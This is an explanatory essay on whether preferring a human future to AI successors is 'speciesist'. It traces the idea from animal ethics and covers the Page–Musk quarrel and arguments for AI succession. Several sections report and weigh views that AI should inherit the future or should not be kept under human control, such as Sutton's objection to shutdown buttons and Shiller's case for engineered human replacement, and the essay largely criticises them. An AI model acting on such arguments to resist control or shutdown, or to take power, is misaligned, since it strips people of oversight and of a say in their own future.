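# The "speciesist" accusation against preferring humans to AI successors

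## What "speciesism" means and how the charge reached AI

Speciesism is the practice of giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Opponents of factory farming and animal experiments brought the word into use in the 1970s, modelling it on "racism" and "sexism". Some technologists and philosophers expect AI to take over from humanity as the main power shaping the future, an outcome called AI succession. Successionists think this would be good, or at least that nobody should resist it. Since the mid-2010s, some of them have also called it speciesist to want the future to stay human. They argue that a bias towards one's own kind is no more respectable than a bias towards one's own race.

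The best-known use of the charge is an insult from one billionaire to another at a party. But the charge also has an argument behind it, with premises drawn from about fifty years of animal ethics. Those premises are more modest than the insult suggests.

### The leaflet and the book

Richard Ryder, then a clinical psychologist at the Warneford Hospital in Oxford, recalls thinking of the word "speciesism" in the bath in 1970. *Science and Speciesism* (Hopster, 2022), a history of the concept, describes the 400-word leaflet he then passed around Oxford. The leaflet used awkward hypothetical cases, some of which Ryder retells in *Speciesism* (2020). If a laboratory crossed a gorilla with a professor of biology, would the offspring go in a cage or a cradle? If the Abominable Snowman turned out to be the last Neanderthal, with a larger brain than ours, would it get a seat at the UN or electrodes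 in its skull? The cases supported a Darwinian argument that, because biologists find no essential break between humans and other animals, an almost total moral divide between them needs some other justification.

In a 1971 essay, Ryder made the comparison with racism explicit. He argued that "race" and "species" are both vague terms that sort living creatures largely by how they look. Most people had condoned racial discrimination two centuries earlier and had since come to condemn it. In his view, discrimination by species rested on the same illogic, and enlightened people might one day abhor it too. Peter Singer, an Australian graduate student in philosophy at Oxford, saw the leaflet, sought Ryder out and later invited him to co-write a book. Ryder declined but gave him research material, and Singer published *Animal Liberation* alone in 1975.

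Singer there defined speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" that favours the interests of one's own species over those of others. His definition rests on the principle of equal consideration of interests, under which like interests count equally, whoever has them. If a pig and a person would suffer equally from the same burn, the pig's interest in avoiding it weighs as much as the person's. Singer drew on two earlier utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, but one need not be a utilitarian to object to speciesism. One need only deny that species membership by itself justifies anything. As Hopster points out, the philosopher Tom Regan rejected Singer's utilitarianism in favour of animal rights and still used the charge of speciesism.

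Someone who wants to rank humans first without appealing to species membership alone will usually name a capacity, such as reason or language. Bentham objected in 1789 that a grown horse or dog reasons and communicates better than a month-old infant, so ranking by reason would put the infant below the animal. He proposed asking "Can they suffer?" instead. Infants grow up, but some adults with severe cognitive disabilities never acquire the capacities in question. More generally, the argument holds that no such capacity is found in every human and in no other animal. A person who still ranks every human above every animal must therefore be relying on species, the criterion in dispute. Most philosophers know this as the argument from marginal cases. Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, finds that name misleading and calls it the argument from species overlap.

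### What equal consideration leaves open

Singer's principle requires equal consideration of interests, which does not mean equal treatment. Dogs have no use for a vote, so denying them one does not disregard their interests. Horta gives the example of two patients whose lives are in equal danger, one from liver disease and one from heart disease. A doctor who gives their interests the same weight will prescribe different treatments. Readers have often taken the principle to be more radical than this. The philosopher Carl Cohen, who defended speciesism in 1986, thought it erased every morally relevant difference between species, which Hopster considers a plain misreading.

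The principle also doesn't hold that all lives have equal worth. Singer thinks that equal pain is equally bad whoever feels it, but that how great a loss death is depends on, among other things, how far the being was aware of itself as existing over time. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher sympathetic to animals, argues that suffering, too, in most cases does more damage in a human life, because that life contains more, such as real accomplishment and relationships of deep mutual understanding. So a consistent anti-speciesist can save a person before a mouse, provided the reason is what each stands to lose. By the same reasoning, a mind with a richer life than any human's would have more to lose than a human does.

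Philosophers also disagree about how to define speciesism, and this matters for the AI debate. Horta defines it as *unjustified* disadvantageous consideration or treatment of those outside some species. On that definition nobody can be a justified speciesist, so anyone who calls a view speciesist still has to argue that it is unjustified. Cohen used the word neutrally, for unequal weight whether justified or not. The neutral sense is more useful for testing the accusation because it leaves open whether preferring humans is justified. The two senses are easy to confuse. When a person admits to preferring humans, which is speciesism at most in the neutral sense, the accuser may treat this as an admission of prejudice.

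Horta's definition is also wide in that it covers discrimination people defend on grounds other than species. Ryder would reserve the term, strictly used, for discrimination that people defend by appeal to species itself. Horta answers that a Klansman who cites the supposedly less developed culture of other races is still a racist. By the same standard, a person who favours humans because of some special relation to them escapes the charge only if that relation is a good reason to favour them.

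### From species to substrate

An AI does not belong to a biological species, so calling a preference for humans over machines "speciesist" requires a further premise about substrate, the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied an early one in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001). He held that it makes no moral difference whether somebody runs on silicon or tissue, so long as the material does not affect how they function or whether they are conscious. He put "carbon-chauvinism" on a level with racism.

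Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its standard form in a later handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Their principle of substrate non-discrimination says that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. A being has moral status if it counts in its own right, so that some things are wrong to do to it for its own sake. A rock has no moral status. They argue for the principle with the same analogy, that substrate lacks moral significance in the same way, and for the same reason, as skin colour. A companion principle says that a designed mind does not count for less than one that came about naturally, if the two are otherwise alike.

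The two conditions limit the principle considerably. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say outright that it does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious or could function as a human being does. They also allow that substrate matters morally wherever it affects consciousness or functioning. A person who doubts that silicon can feel anything can therefore accept the principle, since the doubt concerns whether its conditions are ever met. The principle also applies only to beings with the same functioning and the same experience, and an AI successor would very probably not function just as any human does. Its drives could be quite unlike human ones, and so could its experience, if it had any. The principle does not cover minds that differ in these ways. Comparing them requires Singer's idea of like interests, plus some method for telling when the interests of such different minds are alike.

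Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, start from a more general premise: if one entity deserves a degree of moral consideration that another does not, some relevant difference between them must justify it. Whoever would rank the human higher therefore has to point to such a difference. The premise leaves open which differences are relevant, and much of the later dispute is about that. They also conclude that people would probably owe more to human-grade AIs than to human strangers.

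The argument from species overlap works differently when the other party is a machine. A defender of human priority over animals might appeal to superior reason, but that ground excludes infants. Against a machine more intelligent than any human, the same appeal would give the machine priority. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention two other grounds that people have proposed for the full moral standing of infants and the severely disabled. One is membership of a kind whose members are normally sentient or rational, and the other is a suitable relation to someone who already counts morally. Only the second seems able to favour humans here, because a rational machine might also belong to a rational kind.

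Neither anti-discrimination principle specifies who should inherit the future. Bostrom's 2001 list, which places carbon-chauvinism alongside racism, also contains a second principle that distinguishes actual beings from merely potential ones. It lets the interests of existing persons guide the creation of new ones, and rules out creating beings that one expects to harm those interests. An AI's interests would therefore count once it existed, but existing people would have a say in whether to create it, and building successors that one expected to harm humanity would be forbidden.

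The narrower vice of giving a mind less weight because of its substrate alone came to be called "substratism". The term is at least as old as Reducing Suffering's *Antisubtratism for PlayStation 4?* (2013), a blog post prompted by a game studio's video of a humanlike robot. The post defined substratism as discrimination based on what someone is made of, and compared it to discrimination by sex or race. O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, a note to a dialect society's mailing list, traced the term on Twitter to a later talk on "anti-substratism" in December 2017.

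Psychologists have since tried to measure speciesism against robots. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six experiments in which people treated robots differently from humans even when the two were indistinguishable. Participants thought the robots lacked consciousness or a soul because they were not biological. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than the title suggests, because someone who denies that a robot is conscious may be wrong, but is not discounting an interest they believe it has.

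*Substratism* (Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the moral question. Its five preregistered studies, with 2,129 participants, developed an eight-item scale of the bias and showed that scores on it predicted choices in moral dilemmas and charitable giving. According to a summary by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, which O'Toole reproduces, participants had to imagine exact digital copies of humans, with the same thoughts and capacity for pain. Forced to choose, they favoured protecting one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones. The figure was the same for pigs, which is hard to explain as loyalty to one's own species. The set-up stipulated the conditions that Bostrom and Yudkowsky require, although some participants may not have believed that the copies met them. The bias correlated weakly or not at all with other prejudices, which is slight evidence against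 the idea that substratism and racism come from the same habit of mind, but doesn't affect the moral analogy between them.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, were close friends for years. Page called Musk a speciesist for worrying that machines might replace humanity. Accounts agree on this much but differ on the date, the wording and what followed.

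The earliest of the main accounts, and the only one by a named bystander, is *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), which describes a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Max Tegmark, a physicist, had founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, so he was not neutral, though he portrays Page warmly. After cocktails, Page and Musk argued into the small hours as a growing circle of people listened. According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that only digital life could spread through the galaxy, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page "at times" accused Musk of being "specieist",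 which Tegmark explains as treating life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon, though the strict term for that is substratism.

Tegmark also reports that when the conversation over dinner that evening turned to whether machines would necessarily be conscious, Page called the issue a red herring. If he meant that consciousness makes no moral difference, he dropped a condition that the charge of speciesism depends on. Unconscious machines would have no interests, so preferring conscious people to them does not discount anybody's interests.

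*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, recounts an exchange in which Page asks why consciousness would not be just as valuable if a machine could replicate it. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thinks this is sentimental and calls him a "specist", and Musk answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". The extract gives no source for the scene, but Musk is the most likely one because Isaacson had long access to him.

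Isaacson also sets the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before Google bought the AI company DeepMind. In Isaacson's telling, the quarrel leads to Musk's attempt to stop that purchase. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation, agrees with Tegmark and places the quarrel at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015. It cites interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, two of whom had attended the party. In this version, Page described a future where humans merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", and Musk later described the insult as "the last straw".

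2015 is a much better date for the party, since Tegmark was there and gives the day. But Isaacson also reports that Musk repeatedly raised the dangers of AI with Page in late-night talks, so they may well have had a similar argument earlier. The *Times* version also differs in substance, because the claim that the best intelligence will win a competition is a forecast about power and is unrelated to equal consideration of interests.

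Musk gave his own account in court on 28 April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), he described a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". The account is first-hand and was given under oath, but Musk was seeking more than $150 billion, and his case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity for humanity's benefit.

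Musk had told the story with a different emphasis before. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) collects several of his accounts. In an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, he traced OpenAI's founding to his sense that Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough. He told Isaacson that Page stopped seeing him after Musk hired the scientist Ilya Sutskever away from Google. There is good evidence that Page used the word, but Musk is the only source for the claim that it led to OpenAI's founding.

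Page seems never to have given his own account of the quarrel. Neither Thier nor Roytburg reports any comment from him, and everything known of his reasoning that night comes from other people. The fullest account is from Tegmark, who disagreed with him.

Musk's position has shifted. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this looked increasingly probable. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. In April 2025 Musk repeated the remark but no longer expressed the hope that it was wrong. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported a post in which he treated the spread of superintelligence beyond Earth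 as a condition of success for a biological bootloader. He continued to warn about AI safety, and one can want superintelligence to spread without wanting humans to give way to it. But Musk, who had answered Page by declaring himself pro-human, was now describing humanity's possible success in terms that Page might have used.

### The accusation in four steps

None of the accounts has Page laying out an argument in order. Put together from the principles above, it runs like this:

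1. Species is no reason to give like interests less weight.
2. Substrate is no reason either.
3. AI successors would have interests at least equal to those of humans, or would create at least as much value.
4. Preferring a human future to theirs therefore discounts those interests, or that value, without reason.

The first step is Singer's principle. It has serious opponents, including the philosopher Bernard Williams, who rejected the comparison with racism. The second step is Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, with its conditions. Many people who want a human future could accept both steps, and most of the dispute is over steps 3 and 4.

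Step 3 is a prediction about minds that nobody has built yet. It depends on whether they would be conscious, which many people doubt, and on what they would do with the future once they had it. For the second half of the step, the accuser also needs a separate theory of what makes a future good. Equal consideration is a principle for weighing the interests of the beings affected by a choice, and it doesn't cover how to compare the total value of two futures with different inhabitants.

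Step 4 depends on the words "without reason". People alive now have an interest in not being displaced or killed, and someone who weighs every interest equally must count that one too. Others will say that a special tie to fellow humans is a reason in its own right. A successor that nobody builds has no interests to discount, so the step also requires a view of what people owe, if anything, to beings who may never exist.

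## The arguments for letting AI succeed humanity

If the accusation of speciesism is right, humans deserve no preference over an equally valuable successor, but that alone is not a reason to hand over the world. People who want AI succession, or are comfortable with it, have offered several reasons to do so. Some regard AIs as humanity's children. Others think that nobody can stop the rise of AIs, that AIs would fill the universe with more value, or that their lives would go better than human ones.

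### Machines as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1987 that machines would grow from simple devices into "something transcending everything we know", and that people could take pride in them "when they refer to themselves as our descendants". *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Webb Wright, 2026) describes how readily the young technology industry took to this vision. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec compared humanity to aged parents who fade away while their children seek their own fortunes. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth and that they would be our children.

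Comparing AIs to our children partly answers the fear of being outlived, since most parents hope their children will outlive them. But it conflicts with the charge of speciesism, because parents favour their children for being theirs, and the accuser calls that kind of partiality a prejudice. If a special tie is a good reason to favour someone, people may favour their human descendants over their AI ones. If it isn't, calling AIs our children gives nobody a reason to step aside for them.

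Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that the main political question of this century would become whether to build "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence. The people he calls Cosmists would build them even at the risk of human extinction, because they see creating such minds as humanity's highest purpose. Those he calls Terrans find that risk unacceptable and would fight to stop them, in a war that de Garis expected to kill billions. He leaned towards the Cosmists, with misgivings. A Terran could accept that artilects would have value and still object that the Cosmists are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it.

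### Sutton and the argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is probably the most eminent researcher to speak publicly in favour of succession. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for founding work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the summer of 2023 he spoke on the future of AI in Toronto and then, under the title "AI Succession", at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He laid out his reasoning step by step in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025):

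1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. So even if every step is right, the argument doesn't show that separate machines will replace us.

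Step 4 looks the weakest as stated. Intelligence helps people get power, but the cleverest people seldom run countries, and institutions can hold power over people much cleverer than their officials. Superintelligence might be different, but that needs an argument about how large the gap in intelligence would be. At the Toronto event, the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This objection does little to weaken step 4, because power can shift from one group to another without an extermination.

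Step 1 raises a different problem. Sutton describes the lack of central control as a fact about the world, but he also campaigns to preserve it. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's report of a lecture there, quotes him urging the audience to "resist the calls for centralised control" of AI. If the campaign makes a difference, people could coordinate to slow or prevent succession, and its inevitability is partly a result of the choice he recommends. If succession will come regardless, it's unclear what the campaign is for, except perhaps to influence what kind of succession it is.

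Sutton also places the change in a history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People can create new intelligent beings by having children, but they don't know how a child's intelligence works. The next great stage in his account is design, in which people will build intelligences that they understand and can therefore alter deliberately, and those intelligences will design others. He thinks humans should be proud to bring about this transition. His description fits the AI he hopes for better than today's AI, which developers train on vast amounts of data and only partly understand. Patel worried about giving so much power, so fast, to entities we don't fully understand.

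### From "will happen" to "should be welcomed"

In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) suggests viewing AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". But inevitability alone is not a reason to embrace something. Death is inevitable, and most people who accept this still try to delay it. If something is certain to happen, people have a reason to prepare for it and may have to make the best of it, but whether they should be glad depends on what it is like.

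Patel pressed this point after granting all four steps. He noted that succession covers a wide variety of futures, and that counting AIs as part of humanity wouldn't settle whether to trust them, since the Nazis were human too. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who governs them or who controls the atom bombs. He added that people's openness to change depends on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone in 1900s Russia who thought the tsar was ruining the country would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer.

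Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against "entitlement", the feeling that things should always go humans' way because they were here first. He asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have. He thought people would do better to pursue their own local goals, because rival plans for the whole future lead to conflict. Patel suggested treating AIs as parents treat children, giving them sound values without scripting their lives. Sutton asked whether any values were universal, then accepted something close to Patel's suggestion and said that change ought to be voluntary rather than imposed on people.

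That last concession matters more than he seemed to allow. None of his four steps involves consent, and power would pass to the most intelligent agents whether or not anyone else agreed. If change ought to be voluntary, some of the successions his argument predicts would be morally wrong. After Patel's questions, the argument supports only keeping an open mind about AI successors and being somewhat modest about planning the distant future, both of which Patel could accept.

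### Control, slavery and fear

Sutton also has a moral objection to keeping AI under human control. According to Rifat's report of the Toronto talk, *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves, and that it might be fitting to regard some of them as citizens rather than tools. He exempted systems such as self-driving cars. He later compared AIs to children in an interview for *The Wall Street Journal*. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

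Philosophers have debated a similar objection to controlling AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites Sven Nyholm's view that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. On this view, some forms of control over AI may be bad. The paper also cites Vacek's reply that limited yet considerable control is desirable.

The slavery objection applies only if the AI has moral status. Even then, the objection supports much less than succession. A freed slave gains the rights of a citizen and lives under the same laws as everyone else, but doesn't inherit the country. People could also avoid enslaving such minds by not building them.

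Sutton thinks many safety concerns come from fear. In Singapore he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* (2025) reports that he thinks the concerns are overblown and worries that AI will become a scapegoat for the world's problems. His warning that central authorities may abuse their power is serious. But tracing the concerns to fear does not refute them, because a frightened person can still be right about the danger.

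Sutton objects to humans claiming too much control over the future, whereas the charge of speciesism is about discounting somebody's interests. His objection would apply equally to a successionist who wanted to settle in advance that the future belonged to machines. In the exchange with Patel, he never calls his opponents speciesists or chauvinists. The closest terms he uses are "entitlement" and "human-centric". He applies "human-centric" to his own appeal to science's long effort to understand the mind, before turning to the universe's point of view. In Toronto he spoke of the arrogance of presuming that human goals are the best ones.

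### The universe's point of view

Other successionists care about how much intelligence or consciousness the universe comes to contain. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, and believes people should help by developing AI as fast as possible. The movement's manifesto, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, disclaims any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and contrasts e/acc with transhumanism on this point. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist because he thinks consciousness will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars.

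Someone with no allegiance to biology can still value humans, and is committed only to the principle of substrate non-discrimination. Verdon's position is successionist because he has faith that whatever the process of growing intelligence produces will be good. Even if the universe tends towards greater intelligence, that doesn't show that we should promote it, since the universe also tends towards disorder and the death of stars, which few people feel obliged to speed up.

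Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, shares the cosmic outlook but is much more particular about the successor. He thinks that advanced AI should aim at a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, set the future path of life. In 2025 he held a symposium on the idea for about 100 guests in a $30 million San Francisco mansion, according to the opening of a *WIRED* report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tangermann writes in *Perchance to Dream* that Faggella held the symposium because, in his view, people at the big laboratories know that AI is likely to end humanity but don't talk about it.

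According to *WIRED*, Faggella told his guests that a worthy successor would have to be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep evolving and to generate new kinds of experience. He also called the current race to build such systems reckless and warned that humanity may not be ready for what it is making. He therefore thinks developers should not hurry to build a successor before anybody knows whether it would be worthy. In January 2026 he discussed with the journalist Robert Wright which succession scenarios to avoid, in *AI After Us*.

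Faggella held another symposium in September 2025, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his talk there. He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is currently the torch. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences of bliss and forms of moral value that humans can't imagine, he asked, why not let it? Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he didn't mind if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

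Almost any language model would meet the researcher's standard, but a powerful machine with no inner life would fail Faggella's, however much human text it was trained on. The cosmologist Martin Rees also seems to make consciousness a condition, judging by the title of his interview in Faggella's series The Trajectory, *Martin Rees – If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025). Page's "red herring" remark suggests that he does not, and Verdon's advice to go as fast as possible leaves little time to check whether the machines are conscious.

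Faggella's test is demanding, and nobody yet knows how to apply it, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and a system clever enough to succeed humanity might well be able to appear worthy when it isn't. His torch image also doesn't show that humans should give way, since one torch can light another without going out. To reach that conclusion, a successionist has to add that humans and AI would compete for something.

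### Shiller's case for replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper in *Bioethics* by the philosopher Derek Shiller, begins its argument for succession with two assumptions. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for happiness. The second is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can't be fulfilled.

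Shiller then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle: people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He includes changes in who will exist because large decisions affect which people are later born. Suppose one generation enriches itself by heating the planet. The people who suffer from the heat would never have existed under another policy, so if their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't left them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a lower level of well-being for whoever will exist. He argues that if people have a reason not to choose the lower level, they should have a matching reason to choose a higher one.

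The remaining premise is that land, energy and raw materials are finite. Once artificial beings can live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, the materials that sustain a human population could sustain a better-off artificial one. Shiller concludes that humanity should then "engineer the extinction of the human race". In a footnote, he says that a stronger thesis, that all animal life should be replaced too, is about as plausible.

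He imagines a gradual extinction in which people raise artificial children instead of natural ones, or each human generation is much smaller than the one before. Nobody would be killed or pushed into suicide. He explicitly rejects forcing the change on people who don't want it, and he doesn't claim that anyone should be barred from having natural children. The last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be "the good and decent thing", but leaves open whether humanity has an obligation to do it.

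Shiller answers several objections. Some people would rather improve humans, but he replies that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing human bodies, which weren't designed to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. He adds that designers could include the right amount of any imperfection that makes a life better. If diversity is valuable, he says, artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and a token human population could remain.

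Shiller's argument depends heavily on the words "comparatively low cost to ourselves". He mostly discusses this cost in terms of whether the last generation would be comfortable. But many living people want grandchildren, or want their language or religion to outlast them, and they would count the end of humanity as an enormous loss even if everyone died in comfort. Shiller thinks no weighty justification can be found for wanting human beings always to be around, and compares the attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. His argument needs this charge of speciesism because, if people's wish for humanity to continue counts at full strength, the cost may not be low, and then the Future Beneficence Principle doesn't apply.

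His proposal also addresses a "we" that could decide to let humanity end. Sutton starts by observing that no such collective exists. Without one, humanity could die out unforced only if nearly everyone separately chose not to have human children.

An objection to a related proposal bears on Shiller's assumption about consciousness. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça suggested in 2024 that humanity might prepare artificial successors in case a pandemic or runaway climate change wiped people out. They allowed that these successors might lack subjective experience. The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) that a world of unconscious successors would have doubtful value. Few people, he argues, would choose extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of what they were doing, even if they played superb chess or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously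 read. He thinks the case for conscious successors would be much stronger.

Shiller assumes the successors would be conscious, so Erler's objection doesn't refute him, but it does show that his argument depends heavily on that assumption. Shiller himself calls it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could know whether artificial minds had been created. If no one could know, people who followed his advice could replace a conscious species with machines that experience nothing, and no one would be left who could notice the mistake. The insurance version avoids most of this danger, because the successors would take over only after humanity was already lost. *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, an essay by a critic, accepts this version but rejects choosing an AI successor when human descendants are still possible.

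### Replacement by machines and becoming digital

Many technologists hope to become the successors themselves, rather than be succeeded by separate AIs, by merging with machines or by uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Moravec expected human minds to move into code, and Sutton's conclusion allows for augmented humans. At the New York symposium, Vox found both transhumanists, who wanted some version of humanity to continue on better hardware, and posthumanists, who wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind altogether.

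In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) reserves the term "AI successionists" for people who want autonomous AIs to displace humanity, like an invasive species let loose on an island. Torres complains that current terminology hides another group, including many in Silicon Valley, who reject that outcome but still want posthumans to take over, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that humans must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for digitising.

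Torres also distinguishes the view that biological humans would live alongside posthumans from the view that posthumans would replace them. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources they wanted. This forecast assumes that posthumans would tolerate nothing useless to them. Even if it is correct, someone who naively hopes for coexistence has not endorsed extinction. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another of the examples, would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

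The distinction is still useful because the accusation of speciesism applies differently to the two camps. Someone who hopes to upload has no loyalty to the human body or to neurons. If that person still objects to replacement by separate machines, the accuser can't attribute the objection to species or substrate, because it comes from wanting particular people, or a line of descent from them, to continue.

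### How common the views are

There seems to be no survey of how many AI researchers would welcome succession. People arguing online cite a figure of 5 to 10 per cent of those in AI development, but it has no clear source. The rest of the evidence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from critics. Landymore reports that Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the believers are few but hold very influential positions. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* reports an impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI.

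Vox writes that support for letting AI succeed humanity is "not a fringe view", and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. Former congressman Brad Carson, for example, told the audience that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

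Sympathy for e/acc doesn't necessarily imply support for letting AI succeed humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", but his techno-optimist manifesto, as Webb Wright describes it, presents humanity as the rightful master of the cosmos. For some admirers, e/acc may mean little more than enthusiasm for technology and dislike of regulation.

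## Whether impartial ethics favours AI successors

A person can accept that neither species nor substrate matters in itself and still reject step 3 of the accusation, the prediction that AI successors would matter, or create value, at least as much as humans. Much of the careful writing on this step comes from people who would accept the right kind of non-human future. They mostly discuss "unaligned" AI, whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have, and they disagree about how good a future it would create.

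### Christiano's good successor

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, distinguished moral patients from good successors in his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake, while a good successor is an AI that we should be content to hand the world to. A cruel dictator is a moral patient, so torturing him would be wrong, but that is no reason to put him in charge. Similarly, an AI's suffering could matter a great deal even if its plans for the universe were worthless. Christiano added in the comments that when we choose what AI to build, its preferences seem far more important than its experience.

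People who would be happy for their AI descendants, whatever those AIs chose to do, often feel that way because they picture them as children. Christiano thought it just as accurate to picture them as corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe pursuing some strange analogue of profit. He didn't think either comparison settled whether an AI's flourishing would be good.

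To show that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, he described a strategy he called implausible. People simulate Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution inside the simulation produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They then show its inhabitants the real world and give them control of it. Nobody designed these creatures' values, so they count as unaligned. Because they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, they would soon overtake us and be better placed to control any AI they built.

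We might hand over the world because we value the creatures' flourishing. Christiano also gave a cooperative reason, a version of the golden rule. Suppose many civilisations reach our position, and each risks going extinct or losing its world to a worthless AI. If each were willing to hand over to a simulated civilisation that would do the same in its place, fewer worlds would go to waste, and creatures like us would get a future somewhere, though often not at home. Without that condition, a civilisation would be giving its world to a random successor. Christiano thought that even someone who cares only about the direct effects of their own actions had a reason to take part, because we might be in such a simulation ourselves, and our willingness to share control might persuade whoever runs it to let us out.

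*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on Christiano's essay that was written partly with language models, objects that "nice", his word for the civilisations that pass the test, is hard to define even among humans, and that the simulated creatures might suffer. One reader commented on the essay that predicting how aliens would treat their own simulated aliens might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano was more optimistic, because anyone able to rerun evolution could test the creatures under many conditions. But even if he is right, the argument supports handing over only to successors that have passed such tests, and no AI company is building successors this way.

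Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. People with an aligned AI can take their time and hand over the world later if that seems right, but once they have done so they probably can't take it back. He treats building an unaligned good successor as a plausible Plan B if alignment proves too difficult.

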